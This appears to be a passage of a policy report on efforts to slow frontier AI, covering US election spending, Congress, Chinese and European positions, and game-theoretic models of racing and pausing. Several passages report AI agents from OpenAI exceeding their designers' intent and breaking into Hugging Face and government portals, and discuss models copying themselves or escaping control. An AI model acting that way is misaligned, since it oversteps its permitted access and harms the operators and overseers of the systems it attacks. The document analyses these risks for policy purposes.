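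The donors' politics do not always match their companies' positions. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave Leading the Future $25 million but backed out of a second gift of the same size after OpenAI employees protested. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Anthropic's own draft bill in October would have overridden much of that law.

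Public First did not side with the progressives either. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the group spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of Jeffries's AI commission, defeat a progressive challenger in North Carolina.

### What the money achieved

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but these rates are weak evidence of which group influenced voters more, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won without its help. By late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to an Intercept analysis of federal records that HR NEWS summarised.

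Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans, but a national swing to the Democrats would have produced the same pattern even if the group had spent nothing. The same swing worked against Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks together. Democrats won almost every statewide race in Texas, where he had spent about $224 million on Republicans.

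Leading the Future's best-known victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in New York. The network spent about $8 million against him in the June primary, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million for him. The attacks may have helped him at first. Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that they drew attention to Bores, who had been far from the front of a crowded field.

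In South Carolina, Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, by different counts, trying to keep Senator Darline Graham in office. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, though the spending may have narrowed her defeat.

Money may matter more after an election, when donors want meetings with the people they helped. Even then, it does not guarantee support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

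### What voters said about AI

In September 2025 Gallup found that 80% of American adults thought the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if that meant "developing AI capabilities more slowly" (Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). This wording is useful because it includes a drawback of having rules. But it combines safety with data security, so a person worried about stolen bank details could agree without caring about superintelligence. It also doesn't mention China.

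In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. A voter can call several issues crucial, so the 56% figure doesn't show that AI changed anyone's choice. It also includes people who are mainly angry about electricity bills, because the question covered data centres. Voters in 43 cities approved limits on data centres.

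Other explanations for the Republican defeat are stronger than AI. The Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* emphasises high prices, the Iran war and concern about corruption. AI probably added to a loss that Republicans would have suffered anyway. It gave Democrats a popular issue, and Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that Trump's "beat China" message had not resonated where it needed to.

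### What the new Congress can do

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans there. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If everyone voted, that would be 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

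Trump promised vetoes on election night. Unfinished bills expire with the old Congress, so Sanders, Casar and Trahan will have to reintroduce theirs. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November, which is encouraging for a new bill but far short of the support needed to override a veto.

Concern about electricity costs attracts more Republican support. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect consumers from some of the costs of powering data centres. Those 73 votes would be enough to override a veto if the senators held firm after Trump objected. The bill would have almost no effect on how fast companies develop AI.

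*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that the threat of a veto should push Congress towards light rules that Trump could sign. Londono's employer, the Cato Institute, generally opposes regulation, but he is right that Democrats need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. The obvious bargain would give companies preemption of state laws in exchange for audits and incident reports. Trahan's floor makes that bargain less attractive to industry, because companies would accept new federal duties and still have to obey the strictest states' laws.

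Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Trump needs, as supporters of chip controls are doing with the defence bill. He would then have to veto military or government funding to block the rules. This works best for a short measure with Republican support, such as compulsory incident reporting, and poorly for a ban that divides Democrats.

Congress can use some powers without the president's consent. From January, Democratic committee chairs can call witnesses and issue subpoenas, for example to obtain the unpublished rules officials follow when reviewing new models. They can also investigate companies' safety incidents and block any bill that would simply override state laws. The Senate can reject Trump's nominees.

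Democrats first have to agree on who will lead this work. Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to investigate incidents and help write bills, but it will have no subpoena power.

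At a Washington conference on 1 December, Butler and Fiefia doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. Schruers expected some progress but questioned how far it would go. States may act sooner, since Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, days before the new Congress meets.

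## Do leaders in China and elsewhere divide the same way?

US law does not bind Chinese laboratories, so the effect of a US slowdown depends partly on what China's leaders want. Senior Chinese figures who speak publicly about AI disagree over which systems need limits, but few want the industry to slow down. Three of them discussed the question at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026.

### The Hong Kong forum

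The International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum took place two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays on the pace of AI. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, gave the bluntest reply. "Development is paramount," he said, according to The Free Press Journal's summary of a South China Morning Post report. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as opposing restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another".

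Gao's exception could be broad. OpenAI's agents went well beyond what their designers intended when they attacked Hugging Face in July, and a model that builds its own successor might also choose the successor's goals. If Gao would restrict such systems, he and Amodei fear much the same thing but differ on when to act. Amodei's waiting period would apply to every much more capable model, and Gao's limits only to systems that officials already knew to be dangerous.

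Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion and heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If so, officials may not know in time either. He also said that recursive self-improvement was no longer just a theory, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Even so, he put more weight on continuously monitoring models' behaviour than on slowing development. Monitoring may be enough for a model that leaks data, but it could be too late to contain one that copies itself to other computers.

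Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where companies keep innovating under strict safety rules. The comparison supports Amodei's position at least as much as Gong's, because a regulator must certify an aircraft's design before it can enter passenger service. Gong's call for compulsory incident reports is more useful. The reports would supply some of the evidence he wants, and Amodei and Representative Trahan have asked for the same in the United States.

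Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, went further than any of the three. He said in September that Chinese laboratories could not yet see the risks that American ones reported, and should build faster, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Speed up their pace’*. Xu also has a vested interest, because Huawei sells the chips that faster development would require. But if he is right that Chinese developers cannot yet see the risks, their calm is weak evidence that the danger is exaggerated. Their calm may also be temporary, since with an average lag of about seven months, they could run into the problems of July 2026 early in 2027.

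### What Chinese leaders have said

Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping have both sounded more worried about controlling AI than Trump usually does. At a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian on 24 June, Li spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). He wanted governance to catch up with the technology, which is different from pausing development. In July, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by asking how people should get along with "thinking machines". He also called for secure and controllable AI, as Gong recounted in *From digital to embodied intelligence*, Lin and Chen's (2026) interview for the state newspaper Global Times.

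These phrases are easy to misread in translation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials have long used "secure and controllable" to describe technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. A Chinese chatbot that runs on Huawei chips and avoids forbidden political subjects could fit that description even if no one had studied whether it might escape its developer's control. Xi's statement to Trump in November that AI must stay under human control is harder to read as a reference to foreign suppliers or political content.

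China's government rejected the September proposals for a slowdown within days. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, the foreign ministry replied in one sentence that Beijing saw no reason for a pause and would continue to develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit. Faisal, writing in December, describes a much harsher reply, in which the ministry dismissed the proposals as fearmongering meant to preserve American supremacy. iXBT's account is closer to the event.

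The planned AI law is another sign of hesitation. China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. In May 2026 Beijing confirmed it was speeding up work on one, The Free Press Journal reports. The law would build on existing rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Until the government publishes a draft, outsiders cannot tell whether it will limit the training of powerful models or mainly consolidate the rules on what they produce.

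### Political control and growth

The Chinese Communist Party wants AI to make the economy grow without spreading ideas that threaten its rule. Both aims appear in the rules that China adopted for generative AI in 2023. Companies that offer a chatbot to the public must keep its answers consistent with "core socialist values", and many must register their models and pass a security assessment. But the rules exempt research, as well as models not offered to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a far more capable system without falling under them if it kept the system in house.

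Officials also weakened these rules before adopting them. The Cyberspace Administration, which polices online content, published the first draft alone in April 2023. That draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data were accurate. Six other agencies, including the economic planners and the industry ministry, joined in issuing the final version in July. It asked companies only to take effective steps to improve the data. The economic agencies probably pushed for the change, although the government did not publish their discussions.

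A technical standard from February 2024 reflects both of the party's aims, that chatbots be useful and that they give acceptable answers. To pass, a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a second set, which includes questions about China's history and political system. A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

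The two aims conflict more over agents, which act on their own and can do damage before a censor sees anything. Local governments have promoted OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, while the central authorities worry about its cybersecurity but have not issued unified rules, according to China Policy's *AI follows a ‘mass route’ with stronger application potential*. Local officials have good reason to move quickly, because in August 2025 the State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes speakers at the Shanghai conference in July promoting agents as a source of productivity while smaller sessions discussed how to govern them.

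The party's desire for control could push it toward either pausing or exploiting frontier AI. A system that nobody can control would threaten the party's authority as well as everyone else's. The state can also order a Chinese company to withdraw a product without first persuading a judge, a step that Anthropic's draft bill would require in the United States. But better AI would improve surveillance and censorship, so an official who cares only about political control may still want stronger models soon.

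### How little outsiders can see

Journalists could describe the quarrels inside the White House because officials talked to them anonymously. China's top leaders rarely allow such leaks. The party's seven-member Politburo Standing Committee can settle the largest questions about AI, and it does not publish its debates. Li's warning about losing control and the foreign ministry's rejection of a pause might reflect a disagreement or, equally, one agreed policy explained to two audiences.

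The advisers' views are better evidence of which opinions are permitted than of which side is winning. Gao lectured the Politburo on AI at a study session in 2018. Xue advises the State Council and belonged to a seven-member national committee on AI governance in 2024, according to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024). He also took part in the Beijing meeting that drafted red lines for AI that year. These roles show that senior officials have heard both men's views, but not that the officials took their advice.

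Chinese citizens also cannot elect a politician like Sanders, and the authorities would soon act against an independent group that campaigned against the party's technology policy. One Chinese leader may favour a pause and another may want a crash programme to reach superintelligence first, but outsiders would probably learn of either view only after it had changed a budget, a law or an appointment.

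Chinese commentators are similarly unsure of American motives. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They also expected tighter controls on Chinese AI to follow, which was reasonable, since the Commerce Department tightened chip rules three days before Trump and Xi met in November.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

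Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) says Reuters reported in July that the two countries planned their first official AI talks under Trump. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September and agreed to set up a formal dialogue and an "incident line". Bessent wanted the two sides to agree next on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* adds that he expected another meeting in Shenzhen in about two months.

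The two presidents confirmed the plan in Washington later that week. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's statement called the talks the China-US AI Dialogue. The difference in names matters little by itself, but it shows that the two governments can describe the same meeting differently.

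In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should let the two countries exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He also said it should prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

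Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he also described the agreement as covering "major military actions". The second version is much narrower, because a drone strike that kills the passengers of one car may not count as major. Involvement is also a vague term, and might cover a purely formal approval.

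The Chinese account is more general. According to the Xinhua wording in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That sentence does not mention military decisions. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would go well beyond that agreement if Beijing accepts it.

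On the day he met Xi, Trump told other Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, in a speech quoted by The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That position is compatible with a warning channel, because such a channel doesn't limit what either country builds. But it makes the dialogue less likely to produce shared limits on frontier models.

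By early December the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held their follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal. Officials may have met privately, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong suggested that the two sides next agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report.

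His advice is sensible, because without a definition each government can keep quiet about its own failures. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, Washington would have to learn about it from the company, decide that it was serious enough to report, and convince Beijing that no American agency had ordered it. A phone line would help only with the last step, and only if the other side answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

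### The European Union

Outside the United States and China, the European Union has the most legal power over frontier AI companies. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold that Sanders and Casar chose for their pause. The Act allows such models but requires their developers to test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

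Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. No American federal agency has comparable powers specifically for AI models.

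The Act is weaker on what happens before release. It generally leaves out research on models that a company has not yet put on the market, which is the stage at which the attack on Hugging Face began. It also exempts military uses. A company can avoid some of the Act's burden by keeping a product out of Europe, as Meta said in 2024 it would do with a new version of its Llama model. If the Commission withdrew a leading model, European hospitals and banks would lose a tool for defending their networks.

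European leaders have divided in much the same way as American ones. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, because they worried about holding back European developers such as the French company Mistral. The final Act kept binding rules for these models. The three governments' position was closer to Zuckerberg's than to that of the European Commission, which now has to enforce the law.

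### Britain and countries without a frontier developer

Britain has expertise but little legal power. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models, and its findings on cyberattacks in spring 2026 helped to change minds in Washington. But companies give it access voluntarily, and it cannot demand a model or block a release. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill since taking office. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

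That choice may have kept the institute's access to American companies' models, but Washington can still take that access away. Lutnick's June letter covered every foreign national, with no general exception for allies, so on its face it shut out British government testers. The institute's influence depends on seeing models early, so it has reason not to annoy either the companies or the White House.

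Many other governments, already exposed to the risks of AI, want the strongest American models to protect their own networks. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal as well as American government sites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. An Australian or Japanese government that cannot get a model like Mythos must wait for an American company to find the flaws in its software, or hope that attackers do not find them first. These governments may fear a rogue model and still oppose a delay that leaves them without the best defence.

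China offers them an alternative. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference, Asia Times reports. Xi later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. A country that downloads an open Chinese model can keep using it even if Beijing changes its mind about sharing it, whereas it could lose access to a model that runs on Anthropic's computers. But the Chinese model may be several months behind the best American one, and a few months can matter a lot in cybersecurity. A cloud platform run from China would also create the kind of dependence these countries are trying to escape.

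A few smaller powers have something to bargain with. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI processors. The Match Act's sponsors want allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment, so the Netherlands could ask for reliable access to American models in return. Taiwan could ask too, but a dispute would be riskier for it because it relies on the United States for weapons.

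## Why can a pause fail when many leaders fear the risk?

Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and China's premier, Li Qiang, have all warned that people could lose control of AI, yet companies in the United States and China keep building more capable models. The warnings may be sincere, because a leader who fears a catastrophe can still have reason to race if pausing while others continue would leave most of the danger in place and give a rival the lead.

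### A worked example

In this illustrative game with invented numbers, two countries each choose to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. But if either country races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which both lose 10 points, so each country's average payoff falls by 10p.

If its rival pauses, a country gets 3 by pausing and 4 − 10p by racing, so racing is better when p is below 0.1. If its rival races, the country gets 1 − 10p by pausing and 2 − 10p by racing, so racing is better at any value of p. When p is below 0.1, racing is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and do worse than if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

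Above 0.1, a mutual pause is stable because neither country gains by breaking it. Mutual racing is stable too, since a country that stops alone gives up the lead and still faces the danger. The choice then depends on trust. If q is the probability that the rival will pause, the average payoffs are:

pausing: 3q + (1 − 10p)(1 − q)

racing: (4 − 10p)q + (2 − 10p)(1 − q)

Pausing pays more when 10pq is greater than 1, which means that q must exceed 1/(10p).

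| Outcome for one country | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 3.5 | 2 | −1 |
| It pauses alone | 0.5 | −1 | −4 |
| Both race | 1.5 | 0 | −3 |
| Trust needed before it should pause | No amount is enough | More than 50% | More than 20% |

The result depends on whose estimate of p a leader accepts. A president who accepts an adviser's estimate of 5% will race even if he is certain that the other side would pause. If he accepts a scientist's estimate of 50%, he should pause even if the chance that the other side will too is only one in four. A pause also requires both governments to be worried. If Washington's estimate were 50% and Beijing's 5%, Beijing would race regardless. Washington, knowing this, would race too, because racing would give it −3 and pausing alone −4.

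The threshold of 0.1 applies only to this example, because it depends on the invented loss of 10 points. If a catastrophe meant losing 100 points, a risk just above 1% would make a mutual pause stable. Two people who agree on the probability of disaster can therefore disagree about pausing if one expects a damaging accident and the other expects extinction.

The example also assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If a second racer added more than ten percentage points to the risk, a country would be better off stopping even if its rival continued. But a developer that thinks it is more careful than its competitors will estimate that it adds little to the risk. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each AI company can conclude that it should keep going because the others are worse.

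In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term "prisoner's dilemma" to the companies. The term fits companies whose leaders think the risk is small, but it fits less well for Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Someone who believes that does not want to race alone and mainly needs assurance that others will stop.

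### How competition reduces safety

Developers also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

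A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, they all settle on a safety level of s = µ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams, or on complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A team that could live with a rival's success loses little by being careful, but one that dreads it will accept a higher chance of disaster to win. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer.

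Knowing where rivals stand makes things worse because the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose everyone can see that the leader is ahead by ∆. If the leader takes precautions s, the runner-up can overtake it only by taking precautions weaker than s − ∆, and the runner-up's AI would then succeed with a probability just below s − ∆. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, where e is the enmity between the teams, so the runner-up will stay back only if s is no higher than ∆/e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes precautions of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster.

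The table applies the model's formulas with µ set to 1, so a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would from the largest possible advantage in skill.

| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

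A team that knows nothing about its position in the race has to choose precautions suited to an average race. Once it learns that it is weak, or that someone is close behind, it has a reason to take more risk. But more information can also reduce the danger. Two moderately hostile teams are safer when they know each other's capability than when each knows only its own.

This bears on OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures, because a competitor could learn from them that it is only slightly behind. It also creates a problem for embedded evaluators, because rivals need to know whether a company is keeping its promises but may cut corners if they also learn how advanced its AI is. Evaluators could reduce the problem by reporting publicly whether the company is complying and keeping details of what its AI can do confidential.

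The model leaves out agreements to stop and rests on the assumption that safety always slows development. David Sacks disputes that assumption. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that customers punish unpredictable AI models, so trading some power for reliability is good business. He is probably right about faults that customers notice, but they could not have noticed how OpenAI's agents behaved during an internal test.

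### The Manhattan trap

Some advocates of an American race to superintelligence want a government programme like the Manhattan Project. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to have it a decisive military advantage, and that rival states understand this and care most about their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions but argue that they are reasons not to race.

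One reason is that China might attack an American project before it was finished, a concern familiar from the debate over MAIM. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A system strong enough to defeat a great power's army would also threaten its own developer if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman add that victory could destroy democracy at home by giving too much power to the few people in charge of the system.

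They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather pause if the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

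Katzke and Futerman's argument works against anyone who holds both premises, but few of the leaders who want speed clearly do. They say themselves that most American politicians want a general technological lead, which need not involve a race to superintelligence. Trump talks about winning and denies that AI will take over, while Mark Zuckerberg worries about Meta arriving late. Neither has to accept that winning would bring absolute military power, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

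Much of the conclusion also depends on the numbers chosen. A government confident that it could control the system and deter an attack might value winning alone at 15, and would then race even if it were sure its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman give their own example of a rational state that races. The United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It builds because it fears the second risk more. An agreement would help only if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

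A pause can also fail when the rivals are unequal. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a follower who can each pause or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. Depending on how bad they think the catastrophe would be and how far ahead the leader is, the stable result may be that both pause, that both race, or that either outcome is possible. But sometimes the leader pauses because it fears disaster and has time to wait, while the follower races because this is its best chance of getting ahead.

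That last case resembles what some Americans fear from China. China is several months behind, and Huawei's Eric Xu has urged laboratories there to speed up. Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite expert statements and polls as signs that people increasingly see loss of control as very harmful, which should make a mutual pause more likely. Their paper has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Polls of the public are also weak evidence of what presidents believe.

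Another of their results, however, is that states have more reason to pause when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible, because a race might then bring no prize. When companies announce that AI has begun to build its successors, they may frighten some governments into caution but convince others that superintelligence is possible.

### Domestic politics

People within a country estimate the risk differently, and a president who wants a pause still has to get others to agree. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other abroad and each then has to win approval at home. He used the term "win-set" for all the deals that a country's domestic players would approve. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

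Suppose Beijing would accept a six-month pause only if Washington eased its chip controls, and the Senate would accept one only if the controls stayed. The two presidents could then be unable to agree even if they feared AI equally. The proposed ban on Blackwell sales would make this more likely because it would remove one concession Trump could offer. Putnam noted that limits like these can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that his legislature will accept nothing weaker. This works only if the other side still prefers the remaining offer to no deal.

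A formal treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, as overriding a veto does, so Democrats would again need about 11 Republicans. Trump could sign an executive agreement without the Senate's approval, but a later president could abandon it, as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. Foreign leaders know this and will trust an American promise less. In 1979 Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear missiles, but the Senate never approved it, although both countries largely observed its limits for several years.

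George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) argues that policy becomes harder to change as veto players, the people or bodies whose consent is needed, become more numerous and disagree more. If five veto players each had a 70% chance of accepting a pause, and decided independently, the chance that all five would accept would be about 17%. Politicians influence each other, so the figure could be higher, but even broad support among leaders may not be enough.

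A pause can also fail because American law lets companies train more capable models unless somebody stops them. Supporters of a pause must persuade both Congress and the president, or win enough votes in Congress to override a veto, while supporters of racing need only either Congress or the president to refuse. China's top leaders face fewer formal checks, so they could adopt a pause faster but also abandon it faster, with no independent court or press to expose them.

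But international agreement can change domestic opinion. The most common American objection to a pause is that China would keep developing AI. A Chinese offer to pause that inspectors could verify would remove that objection, and might win over senators who care more about security than speed. Chinese officials have not made such an offer, and Trump's opposition to international regulation makes one unlikely.

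### What inspectors could see

Employees of several AI companies wrote in their July letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) reported. They wanted the US government to support international work on those tools, some of which already exist in a basic form.

| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
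|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity records | Large data centres, their construction and power use | What the computers are doing; small or disguised sites |
| Sales records and location tracking | How many chips a company has bought and where they are | Smuggled chips and those made by an uncooperative country |
| Logs kept by the chips | How much computing a job used | Its purpose, or chips that someone has tampered with |
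| Inspectors inside a company | Code, training plans and how staff use a new model | Work at sites they don't know about |

Satellites are most useful for finding the largest data centres, which are hard to hide. But satellite images don't show whether a data centre is training a new model or using an existing one to answer customers' questions. Companies now also train models by having them attempt enormous numbers of tasks and rewarding success, which makes training look more like ordinary use, even in a chip's own records.

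Chips that inspectors miss limit what any count can prove. Feith cited a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China. If inspectors found 99% of them, they would still miss 6,600. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, those chips could reach the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill in about six weeks. A run a hundred times larger would take them about 12 years. Inspectors could therefore be reasonably confident of ruling out the biggest secret training runs, but much less confident about smaller ones, which become more dangerous as methods improve.

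People inside a laboratory can see activity that satellites and chips can't detect, such as a company using its newest model for capability research during a waiting period, but they can also see its trade secrets. The problem is worse between states. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often also reveal enough to threaten the inspected state's security. Agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell the forbidden activity from permitted ones, and when that activity is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

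Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. That was easier to believe in 2024, when they imagined a separate state programme. The companies now closest to superintelligence also sell chatbots and supply the Pentagon, using much the same chips for all of this work. When forbidden work looks like permitted work, a state can cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. It joined the 1972 convention banning them, which had no inspection system, and secretly ran a huge programme in laboratories that could pass for civilian ones. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping training clusters apart from computers in military use. This would help, but companies and armed forces would have to reorganise their data centres before inspections began.

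In the worked example, at a risk of 20%, verification only has to make each side more than 50% confident that the other has stopped. At a risk of 5%, even perfect verification fails, because a country would race after seeing proof of its rival's restraint. An agreement would then need penalties. If a country lost 1 point each time it was caught cheating, inspectors would have to catch it more than half the time to deter it. An unnamed expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought such a deal could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, which is plausible because missiles are easier to count than training runs.

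### The antitrust obstacle

American companies that wanted to pause together could break the law by agreeing to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. Felstead explains that these include agreements between competitors to limit output, which a joint promise to stop developing models closely resembles.

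Each term that would make a pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. Felstead considers a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a company would stop work when its model failed a safety test, and others would then stop work on similar models. To make this pause credible, the companies would need to commit themselves, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheats. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

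Safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous construction, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Felstead thinks judges might be more receptive to a safety defence if the risk to outsiders were catastrophic. Still, few company lawyers would want to test this, because a company that lost would have to pay three times the damages.

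In September Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let rival laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Sacks, who has no power to grant or refuse a waiver, rejected the idea in the same post where he told the companies to slow down on their own. He wrote, "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel".

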